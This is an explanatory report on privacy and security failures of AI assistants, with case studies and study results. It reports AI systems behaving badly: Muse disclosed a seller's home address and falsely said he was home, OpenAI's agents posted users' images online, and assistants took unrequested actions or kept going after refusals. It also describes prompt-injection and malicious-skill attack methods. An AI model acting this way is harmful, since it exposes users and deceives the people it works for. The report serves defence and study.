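| Sender | Robb, or Muse after checking with him | Muse, writing as Robb |
| Recipient | A buyer whose offer Robb had accepted | A buyer whose offer Muse had accepted |
| Subject | Robb | Robb |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Transmission principle | Robb approves the sale before anyone gets the address | A standing permission covers the whole account |

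The main failure was in the transmission principle, the terms on which the address could be shared. Robb had supplied it for pickups he agreed to, but Muse treated a general permission to act in his account as permission to disclose what the account contained. Sellers often give buyers their address, so neither the type of information nor the kind of recipient was wrong in itself. The sender also mattered, because the buyer believed he was dealing with Robb and had no reason to ask whether Robb really was at home.

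Meta had built a control outside the model, much like the reference monitor that security researchers recommend. SiliconANGLE reports that all of Muse's interactions with the outside world pass through a component that the agent can't override. Muse asks the user to approve an action only when no existing policy authorises it. If Robb's "always allow" permission counted as such a policy, the control worked as designed and still let the address out. A monitor can only enforce its policy, and this policy apparently didn't distinguish answering a question about a keyboard from telling someone where the seller lives.

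Narrower permissions were possible. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and Muse should ask before more sensitive actions. Meta's executives worried that people asked to approve every small step would start approving without looking. Their concern is reasonable, but sending a home address to an unknown buyer is sensitive enough that Muse should ask first.

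Muse also falsely told the buyer that Robb was at home. In TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse tells Robb that it should probably stop saying so when it can't verify it. A truthful reply could have been worse, because a stranger who had the address would have learned that nobody was in. Muse should have contacted Robb before answering the buyer.

Testing a model on its own could show that it would give a buyer the seller's address, but not whether doing so was a mistake, because that depends on what the seller had authorised. A tester would have to reproduce the stored address, the standing permission and a buyer making an offer while the seller isn't watching the screen.

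### From an upload to an image-hosting site

Developers can often read what users supply, even if their policies don't permit it. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged this about the virtual machines that Muse runs on. Developers also often reuse this information as a matter of policy, and users may have agreed to some of that reuse.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). No user had asked for the images to be posted there, and the agents weren't working for the people who had uploaded them.

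| Stage | Who could see the image | What the user had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| The user uploads an image to ChatGPT | The user and OpenAI | Use of the image to answer the request |
| OpenAI removes account details and prepares the image for training | OpenAI | Training, because the user hadn't opted out |
| The image becomes available to agents in the research environment | OpenAI and its agents | Training, though few users would picture this |
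| An agent posts the image to an outside site | Anyone with the link | Nothing that covers it |
| OpenAI asks the site to remove it | Anyone who kept a copy, and anyone with the link until the site acts | Nothing that covers it |

Saying that users "agreed" to the second stage overstates their consent. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, which tracks the policy's wording, reports that OpenAI trains on prompts and uploaded files unless the user opts out. Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem* says the affected users had allowed this. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, more accurately says that they had not opted out. Some may have decided to help improve the model, and others may never have seen the setting. Other people who appear in users' photographs had no setting to change.

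OpenAI tried to protect the images before reusing them. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removes account details, then uses a filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that such data may still contain personal details. A face, a street sign or a school uniform could identify someone in an image even with no accompanying text.

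Anonymisation also prevented OpenAI from telling the affected users, because it can't connect the images to their accounts. If it had kept a way to trace each image, it could have warned them, but it would also have kept the connection that anonymisation was supposed to break.

The severity of the leak is hard to judge. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* notes that OpenAI wouldn't say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people. The links were unlisted, so perhaps nobody outside OpenAI and the hosting companies opened them. The count of 53 also includes only the images OpenAI had found by late September, early in a review it expected to take months.

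Users could not have noticed any of this. Edgars Nemse, who runs a foundation that develops ways to settle disputes between AI agents, told The National that ordinary users can't audit a laboratory's research environment. A hosting company would see only an ordinary upload. OpenAI could have checked for user images leaving its network, or kept those images away from agents with open internet access. The leaks happened before it added new safeguards following the Hugging Face break-in.

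### What the remedies cost

OpenAI's different defaults for consumers and businesses give a rough idea of how private defaults can protect people. It trains on consumers' data unless they opt out, but it doesn't train on business data unless an administrator opts in, so a business customer's images could have been exposed only if someone had chosen to allow training. Privacy International recommends strong private defaults for assistants, and describes how Microsoft switched Recall off by default after widespread criticism. The organisation campaigns for privacy and doesn't estimate the drawbacks of such defaults. Developers lose training data, and users who never find a setting miss a feature they might have liked. Private defaults also don't protect someone who needs to change them. Robb, for example, had to give Muse access to Marketplace if he wanted it to sell anything.

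Expiry limits how long a mistake can last. A shared link that stops working after a week gives search engines less time to find it, and if memories expired after a month, the note about the hospital would have been gone before the landlord wrote. But the firm might need that note a year later, if the tax office asked why the accounts had been late. Expiry also can't recover what someone has already copied. It wouldn't have helped Robb, who learned within a day of starting the experiment that a buyer had been to his home.

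A preview of the audience works best when the user is present and the audience is easy to name. Before creating a link, the employee could see that anyone who has it can read about the bakery's wages. Robb wasn't looking when Muse sent his address, so he would have needed the preview earlier, when he granted the permission. It could have warned him that Muse might give his home address to any buyer without asking first. A list of everything Muse might disclose would be too long for most people to read, so Meta would have to choose which disclosures deserve a warning.

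Rules on where private information can go work without anyone watching, but someone has to write them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) discusses a rule that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognised airlines. The paper explains that this would block a user who wants to book through a specialist travel agency, and would still share too much for someone who never wants those details sent. Rules therefore have to vary between users, so either users have to do more work or the software has to infer more of their preferences.

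They reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set such rules. Of the twelve that tried to save users effort, five enforced the rules without relying on an AI's judgement and two defined the rules formally, but none did both. Some of the 21 use information-flow control, but their users can often label only their own requests and not data from elsewhere, so an address stored in a Marketplace profile could go unlabelled.

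Even a precise rule, such as releasing Robb's address only after the seller accepted an offer, could have failed to protect him. Muse accepted the offer from Robb's account, so Marketplace's records would have shown that the seller had agreed. The software enforcing the rule would also have had to distinguish Muse's acceptance from Robb's.

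## Devices, connected services and add-ons

Meta makes both Muse and Marketplace, so it could have changed the rules on both sides, but many assistants connect products from several makers. Suppose the accountancy employee's laptop has an assistant built into its operating system, and she installs an add-on that books couriers. The operating system lets the assistant read her calendar, the assistant copies the relevant entry into a booking, and the add-on sends the booking to a courier company. The entry reads "collect restaurant's records, owner in hospital", so the courier company now knows about a client's health. The operating system's maker had approved calendar access, the assistant's developer had approved add-ons that receive details of a task, and the add-on's author had designed it to pass on whatever it received, but nobody had reviewed how the three would work together.

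The assistant's developer could have prevented this most cheaply, by giving the add-on only an address and a time.

### Assistants built into the operating system

When a model runs on the employee's laptop, the request doesn't have to travel to a developer's server. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, accept that this reduces exposure, but point out that running locally determines only where the computation happens. Someone still has to decide what the assistant reads, keeps and sends. Chung and Badhe place those decisions at five control points.

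| Control point | What it governs | What could go wrong at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which apps and files the assistant may use | It searches the employee's personal email for a work task |
| Context | Which material belongs in the task, and whose words count as instructions | The hospital note goes into the courier booking |
| Model and memory | What the assistant retrieves, infers and stores | A summary of a deleted email stays in the search index |
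| Tools and outside routes | Actions, diagnostic reports and transfers to a cloud model | The laptop passes a difficult request to a cloud server without telling her |
| Changes | Updates, administrators' policies and debugging | An update makes her screenshots searchable |

The parties include the user, other people who use the device, makers of other apps, and anyone whose text the assistant reads. They also include the operating system's maker, any employer or parent who manages the device, the recipients of the assistant's actions, cloud operators, and auditors.

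Chung and Badhe describe six ways in which privacy can fail even when the model runs locally. In access expansion, an app indirectly uses a source that its task doesn't justify. In context collapse, material from one part of a person's life affects another. In inference amplification, the assistant works out a sensitive fact that no source stated. Data can also persist after its task has ended, or leave through an action such as sending a message. Finally, in governance drift, an update or a new policy widens access after the system has been reviewed.

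Microsoft's Recall, which saves pictures of the screen, shows how narrow a claim about local processing can be. Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses the pictures without cloud processing. But feedback screenshots, diagnostic data and requests for information about web pages follow separate paths, and an auditor would have to examine each one.

The paper offers a framework and reports no measurements of devices. Chung and Badhe applied it to public documentation for Recall, two Apple systems and Google's on-device Gemini Nano. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four scored 1 for both limiting access to data and keeping contexts apart, which means that the documents describe only coarse limits. None received a score for tools and outside routes, because the documents left too much unresolved. That isn't evidence that the products leak. Both researchers work at Google, one of the companies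 assessed, and the only other person to rate the documents was a colleague. Chung and Badhe propose tests, such as planting a marked fact in personal mail and checking whether it turns up in work output, but they didn't run them.

Most of these failures are easiest for the operating system's maker to fix, because its software already sits between the assistant and every source. An add-on's author, by contrast, can't tell which account a sentence came from.

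### An invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested attacks on an assistant that also controls a home, using only their own accounts and apartments. As in the calendar attack described earlier, an outsider's invitation contained injected instructions, and the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about upcoming events.

Gemini used a central model to direct separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices. Google had tried to isolate these agents by letting only the central model start them and by keeping each agent's working text private. But each agent's output went back to the central model, and the calendar agent's output included the invitation, which anyone could have sent. After the user's next message, which had nothing to do with the house, the invitation's text caused the central model to start the home agent,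 which could move things in an apartment.

The researchers opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. On Android phones, they also got Gemini to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, and send out meeting titles and the subject of an email. The paper counts 14 attack scenarios, but its text describes only 11 as carried out. Of the other three, the phishing and worm scenarios extend attacks that had worked, and the disinformation scenario relies on someone else's demonstration.

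Physical effects change the risk because the harm may remain after the command is reversed. Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from car cybersecurity that rates each attack by its most serious effect and how easy it is to carry out. They rated opening the windows as a minor disruption, since the user can close them again, but as a severe threat to safety, because a burglar might get in first. Opening the windows also put anyone else at home at risk, including people who had never used Gemini.

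The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or above. Their "likelihood" score measures how easy an attack is, so attacks that need only cheap equipment and little preparation score higher. It doesn't estimate how often people will attempt them, and few homes have windows that an assistant can open.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks and filmed them. Google said internal testing had validated the changes, but its statement gives no success rates. The researchers estimate that five safeguards they proposed could reduce every risk to medium or below, but they didn't repeat the attacks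 with those safeguards in place.

Google could have prevented the home attacks most easily by requiring confirmation for any device action once outside text had entered the conversation. A manufacturer of connected windows could add a second check, but its product receives a valid command from the owner's account and no information about the invitation. Users could accept invitations only from known senders, but that wouldn't stop a former partner or a colleague.

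### An add-on from author to update

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an assistant how to do a particular job. The assistant adds the instructions to the model's input and can run the scripts with its own permissions. OpenClaw, the software behind Ash and Jarvis, has a public registry of skills called ClawHub.

*VeriGrey* (2026) reports that anyone with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing software, can upload a skill to ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the account had to be more than a week old, and no registry verified the publisher's identity. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, disclosed by the firm Koi Security in February 2026, twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency, and one of those accounts published 677 of them. ClawHub could easily have limited the damage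 by capping how many skills a new account may publish, though a patient attacker could open more accounts.

A skill's ranking in the registry affects who finds it. The ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings to put their skills above legitimate ones. Users had few opinions from other people to consult. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, to 65,175 listings in June 2026, and that 78 per cent of them had neither a star nor a comment.

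Agents sometimes install skills that no person chose. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that when OpenClaw's software can't determine which skill a request refers to, it takes the top search result from ClawHub. One of ClawHub's most popular skills lets agents find and add other skills.

The harmful program may also be outside the skill. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86 per cent told the user or agent to install a supposed prerequisite first. A reviewer who read only the folder might see an ordinary set-up step. The paper acknowledges that the percentage mostly reflects a few large campaigns. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the same collection, leaving only 193 skills.

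OpenClaw's default access is so broad that a skill for converting recipes can reach the same passwords as a skill for managing a server. OpenClaw's developers are in the best position to fix this, by limiting each skill to the rights it declares and the owner accepts. Otherwise, every owner has to build those limits separately.

Finally, the files behind a listing can change after someone has checked them. Some registries only link to skills stored on GitHub. If an author changes their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to register the old one and put new files at the old address. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven abandoned repositories that could be taken over this way, with 121 skills depending on them. They reserved the usernames so nobody else could take them. Half of the affected skills had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. These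 registries could prevent such takeovers by distributing their own stored copies, as ClawHub does.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scanners marked 46.8 per cent of its skills as suspicious, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed only 0.16 per cent of a larger collection as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) also ran a detector on a large collection and checked its results by hand. The studies differed in their samples and research questions.

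| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Automatic screening, test runs and two reviewers | 157 confirmed malicious |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills from seven registries | A new detector, then manual review | 620 flagged, 400 confirmed |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases | A language model compared each skill with the software project around it | 15 still suspicious |
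| Xiong and Zhang | 180 ClawHub skills, weighted to represent 276 | Two reviewers' judgements compared with three scanners | Scanners caught 22 to 61 per cent of the skills that reviewers flagged |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | 1,477 labelled skills | Six detectors, some with several language models | The best overall missed 7.0 per cent of malicious skills and blocked 6.3 per cent of harmless ones |

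Yang, Ying and colleagues re-examined the 157 confirmed cases and judged only 95 malicious and 34 harmless. The other 28 were either risky without clear intent to harm or impossible to classify. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers used a wider standard, flagging anything that deserved a person's attention, so their results are not a count of malicious skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues' check left 15 cases, which suggests that most warnings are false alarms, but their method could have missed real attacks. They counted a case only if the whole project looked suspicious, which could have excluded a malicious skill inside a respectable project. They also left out ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because skills there have no surrounding project to compare them with. Two reviewers checked a sample of 18 projects and found all of them harmless.

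False alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. In a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 0.16 per cent, or 160, were malicious, the best detector in the comparison would catch about 149 of them but also block about 6,300 harmless skills. Only about one blocked skill in 43 would be malicious. Real registries won't match these error rates exactly, because many of the test skills were artificial, but any similar rate would leave reviewers with many harmless skills to review.

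ClawHub's own rule-based scanner, by contrast, blocked none of the harmless skills in the test but caught only 7.4 per cent of the malicious ones. ClawHub also runs other scanners, but *MalSkills* still found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to check their listings, including ClawHub.

Many false alarms came from judging an action without considering the relationship between the sender and the recipient. One detector blocked a telephone-call skill for sending a secret key to an outside service, but that service had issued the key, and the skill was sending it back to log in. Sending the key anywhere else would be theft. Detectors that used language models were generally better than fixed rules at telling such cases apart, though they sometimes identified a real threat and then dismissed it.

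### Review, signing and isolation

Registry review can remove known malicious code and repeated copies before many people install them. It can't guarantee the safety of a program that a skill downloads later, or of a connected service whose behaviour changes. It also can't establish how much damage a skill might do on a particular computer, because that depends on the permissions the owner has given the assistant.

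A publisher who signs files attaches cryptographic proof that they came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered them since. If the assistant checked new files against the original author's key, it would detect files from a stranger who had taken over an abandoned GitHub address. But signing doesn't show whether a publisher is honest, and the ClawHavoc accounts could have signed their own malicious skills.

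Isolation runs an add-on in a restricted environment where it can reach only some files and network connections. It could have kept many ClawHavoc skills away from stored passwords. It wouldn't have helped with the courier booking, because that add-on needed both the calendar entry and a connection to the courier company. Isolating a skill's scripts also doesn't stop the model from reading the skill's written instructions, which can change how the assistant uses its other tools.

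There is little evidence on how well such controls work. A review by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), also titled *Agents of Chaos* but separate from the experiment on Ash and Jarvis, lists 660 claims in the literature that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them.

Browser extensions need a different check because they may have no connection to the assistant. An extension with permission to read every page can read a conversation on the assistant's website as the employee sees it. An update could add this behaviour to an ad blocker she installed years ago. The assistant's developer would probably see nothing unusual, and testing the model couldn't reveal the problem. At the firm, the administrator could most easily prevent this by allowing only a short list of approved extensions. At home, the company that runs the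 extension store is better placed than the user to examine updates.

### Assistants exposed to the internet

People who run OpenClaw on their own computers take on work that a company would otherwise do. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, which receives messages from services such as WhatsApp. The gateway gathers the chat history, skills and permitted tools, then calls the model.

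The gateway's designers expected connections only from the same machine. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the gateway often becomes reachable from the public internet because owners misconfigure Docker (a tool for packaging and running software), install it on a cloud server or open it deliberately. An inexperienced owner might move the assistant to a rented server so it keeps working when her laptop is closed. A network setting that was harmless at home could then let anyone connect. Her own messages would still arrive normally, so she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

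*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that these assistants need account credentials, local files and keys for paid AI services, and that some owners use them to control smart-home devices or trade shares. A stranger who gained control of an assistant could use the same access. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's connection interface was one of the two largest sources of weaknesses. An attacker who compromises the gateway gains access to every component it connects.

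Holzbauer and colleagues cite a count of 55,561 OpenClaw installations visible on the internet in early 2026. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and records which services answer. It doesn't measure how many installations would have let a stranger in, since some may have required a password. Some owners may also have run several installations, and some installations may have been decoys set up by researchers.

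Other figures measure different things or have no stated method. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that scans had found more than 900 gateways without authentication by January 2026. *ASTELD* repeats a claim of more than 500,000 exposed installations in late March, about nine times the Shodan count, but doesn't explain the method behind the claim.

OpenClaw's developers could reduce this exposure most easily by making the gateway reject connections from other machines until the owner has set up a login. Companies that rent out servers with OpenClaw preinstalled could do the same. But keeping the gateway off the internet doesn't prevent every attack. Holzbauer and colleagues mention a flaw called ClawJacked, since fixed, that let attackers take control of OpenClaw through a connection to the owner's own machine.

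## How users decide what to trust and what to approve

Many safeguards rely on the user to approve or reject an action. Google began asking users to confirm more actions after researchers used Gemini to open an apartment's windows. Meta's Muse asks for approval when no existing policy covers an action. These safeguards work only if people can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and keep checking after a hundred prompts. Several studies from 2026 tested whether they can.

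### Fluency, brand and past success

The employee at the accountancy firm can't see how her assistant produced a draft, so she trusts it because it reads well, a well-known company makes the product, and the last fifty drafts were fine. Fifty good drafts are decent evidence about the next one if the assistant produces it in the same way, but they are very little evidence if it draws on a thief's email. Fluency is a worse guide, because a model can write an equally smooth letter whether or not it has attached the right file. The maker's reputation isn't evidence about the settings her own administrator chose.

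People rely on these signs anyway. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give coding assistants, then ran a broader survey of 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 57.0 per cent were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation.

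In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with assistants that the researchers had tampered with, and every task contained an attack. One participant checked the first few results and, when those matched, trusted the rest. A teacher who used to think AI's work needed checking two or three times decided that this assistant was "just fine".

A warning can make an assistant seem safer. Participants who saw warnings but missed the attack often trusted the assistant more afterward. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

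### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means depending on an assistant more than its performance justifies. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing work that it does well.

Suppose the firm's assistant gets 1 in 100 filing deadlines wrong and attaches the wrong file to 1 in 20 messages. An employee who sends everything unchecked relies on it too much, especially for attachments. A colleague who looks up every deadline and rewrites every letter relies on it too little, and loses the time the product was meant to save. An employee whose reliance matched the assistant's error rates would open every attachment but look up a deadline only when missing it would be expensive.

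Nobody at the firm knows these error rates, and an update could change them. The employee sees only the mistakes she catches, so if she stops checking attachments, the assistant will appear to have improved.

### From proposal to action

When an assistant asks for approval, what it proposes, what the screen shows, what the user infers and what the software then does can all differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions injected into a supplier's note cause the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into the report.

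| Stage | In the invoice example |
|---|---|
| What the assistant proposes | Sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows |
| What the screen shows | A permitted action, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name |
| What the user infers | The auditor will receive the totals |
| What the software does | It sends the auditor the raw rows |

Nothing on the screen is false, so the user could spot the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step and to the restriction she had set. The accountancy employee who unknowingly approved sending out the restaurant's payroll was in a similar position.

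The software might also do something the user didn't approve if the details of the action change after she reviews it. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the system to check again before acting.

The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding assistant, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. The researchers suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires a password, instead of only forbidding the assistant to open the password file.

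Hossain and colleagues tested how much the interface affects users' decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
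| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last interface showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the events that supported this. The volunteer had to judge whether that broke the restriction.

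Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further, but this is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last interface had 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

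The analysis was exploratory, with only 20 people per interface. The two simpler screens also left out the user's restriction. A real user might remember it, so these screens may work somewhat better in practice than they did in the study.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 1,000 times and five of the requests are harmful. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the harmful ones stops two and lets three through. If she spends five seconds on each of the 995 harmless requests, they take her about 83 minutes.

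A more informative screen reduces harm but takes more of the reviewer's time. At the rates for Hossain and colleagues' last interface, a reviewer would let through about one harmful request. But they would also wrongly refuse about 140 harmless ones, and would spend more than nine hours on the harmless requests at 33 seconds each. These projections are rough because half of the requests in the study were harmful, and a reviewer who sees one harmful request in 200 would probably read faster and miss more.

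Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, accepted 93 per cent of such prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer of the 1,000 requests above would approve 99.5 per cent.

To measure what people miss, researchers have to insert requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. At that rate, a reviewer would stop, on average, fewer than one of the five harmful requests.

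Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early on.

The testers were not protecting their own projects, and Anthropic used the results to justify making "auto mode" the default in its own product. In auto mode, a second model checks actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. This model blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, it missed 17 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

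Practitioners know that their attention is limited. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, while 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the survey did not test whether the careful readers would catch a dangerous command.

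Other users avoid the prompts altogether. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Rules set in advance

Users could also settle these questions once, before the assistant starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including inbox tasks and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $12 travel insurance policy or reading private messages.

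One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Result | Approve every action (34 people) | Automatic review (44 people) | Users' own rules (35 people) |
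|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when prompted about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. It blocked reliably fewer than the group that approved every action, but its difference from the automatic review group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required actions, and no group felt reliably more in control than the others.

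Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed their decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without blocking any required ones, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That was understandable, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

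Users may want an action they didn't request. All 31 people in this group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and some may have been glad of the suggestion. The study therefore measures how far the assistant went beyond its original task rather than how much harm it did. But some approvals do look like lapses, since participants approved 24 of the assistant's 56 requests to take an action that they had earlier said it should never take.

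Yan couldn't establish why approval was more common in this group. It may be partly because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw the prompts they would have refused, so more of the answers came from the more permissive participants. That can't explain why the group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, because the total includes actions blocked by "never" rules.

The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The automatic-review group saw the same seven unrequested actions among fewer other prompts but didn't block more of them. Sessions averaged only about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens after weeks of use, and it involved no real money or private data. More than half of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

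More specific rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. Asking her to confirm the rule would help, but she might approve that prompt without reading it too.

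### Noticing a compromised assistant

Users who see an approval prompt know they have something to decide. Li and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which the assistant appears to be doing its job but is working against the user. Each participant worked on three of nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed how the assistant ranked job candidates. In another, the assistant inflated the price of a competing travel option.

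Participants received one of three kinds of warning. The researchers then asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Attacks noticed | Attacks correctly described |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 17.2% |

A third group, which saw a reminder beside each response, noticed 20.0 per cent.

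The paper presents the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but its counts fit a share of tasks. In another table, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 per cent, noticed an attack. That is higher than the headline figure, but 72 per cent of participants still noticed no attack in any of their three tasks.

The comparison between warnings is less reliable. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its method, but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Without knowing why the group sizes don't match, it is hard to be confident that the warnings caused the whole difference in the groups' results. The study also used only compromised assistants, so it can't show how many people would have reported something odd about an uncompromised one.

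Interrupting people seemed to help most when they could easily check the result. For a cover letter, participants noticed 6.3 per cent of attacks with the initial notice and 40 per cent with the interrupting alert. For the travel booking, they noticed 7.9 and 15 per cent. Participants could check the letter by rereading it, but they would have needed to know the true price to discover that the fare was inflated.

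### Does experience with code help?

Li and colleagues argue that technical experts can be more vulnerable than other people, because they judge the quality of the output and trust the process that produced it. Their evidence is weak. Among participants who saw only the initial notice, those with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks (about 14 of 207 tasks) and the others noticed 9.6 per cent (about 33 of 342). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

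In one coding task, the assistant recommended a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed, while 8.1 per cent of the others did. That 8.1 per cent is probably only three people, so it is safer to conclude that expertise gave no visible protection. Confidence didn't help either. Participants who felt very able to identify problems with AI noticed 8.0 per cent of attacks and those who felt less able noticed 8.9 per cent, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

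In an eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues, developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which students using coding assistants completed more of their initial task but understood the code less well. Poorer understanding could make security flaws harder to spot, but none of these results shows that using an assistant makes programmers less alert to security.

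### Trust borrowed from a web address

Criminals can exploit an assistant's reputation without attacking the assistant. *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (Malwarebytes, December 2025) describes an infection that began when someone searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac. A sponsored result led to a shared conversation on the genuine ChatGPT website, according to *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (IT Brew, 2025). The conversation looked like ordinary troubleshooting advice but included a command that installed data-stealing software. Researchers found a similar conversation on Grok, xAI's assistant.

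The victim had reason to trust the page because its address was genuine and its advice looked plausible. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, a report by Huntress, the security firm that investigated the case, notes that people routinely copy such commands from sources they trust, including support forums and AI conversations.

The reader trusted the page because of OpenAI's name, but the address showed only that OpenAI hosted it, not who had prepared the conversation. She hadn't asked the question herself and couldn't tell how the answer had been produced. IT Brew raises the possibility that attackers displayed text from elsewhere as though ChatGPT had generated it.

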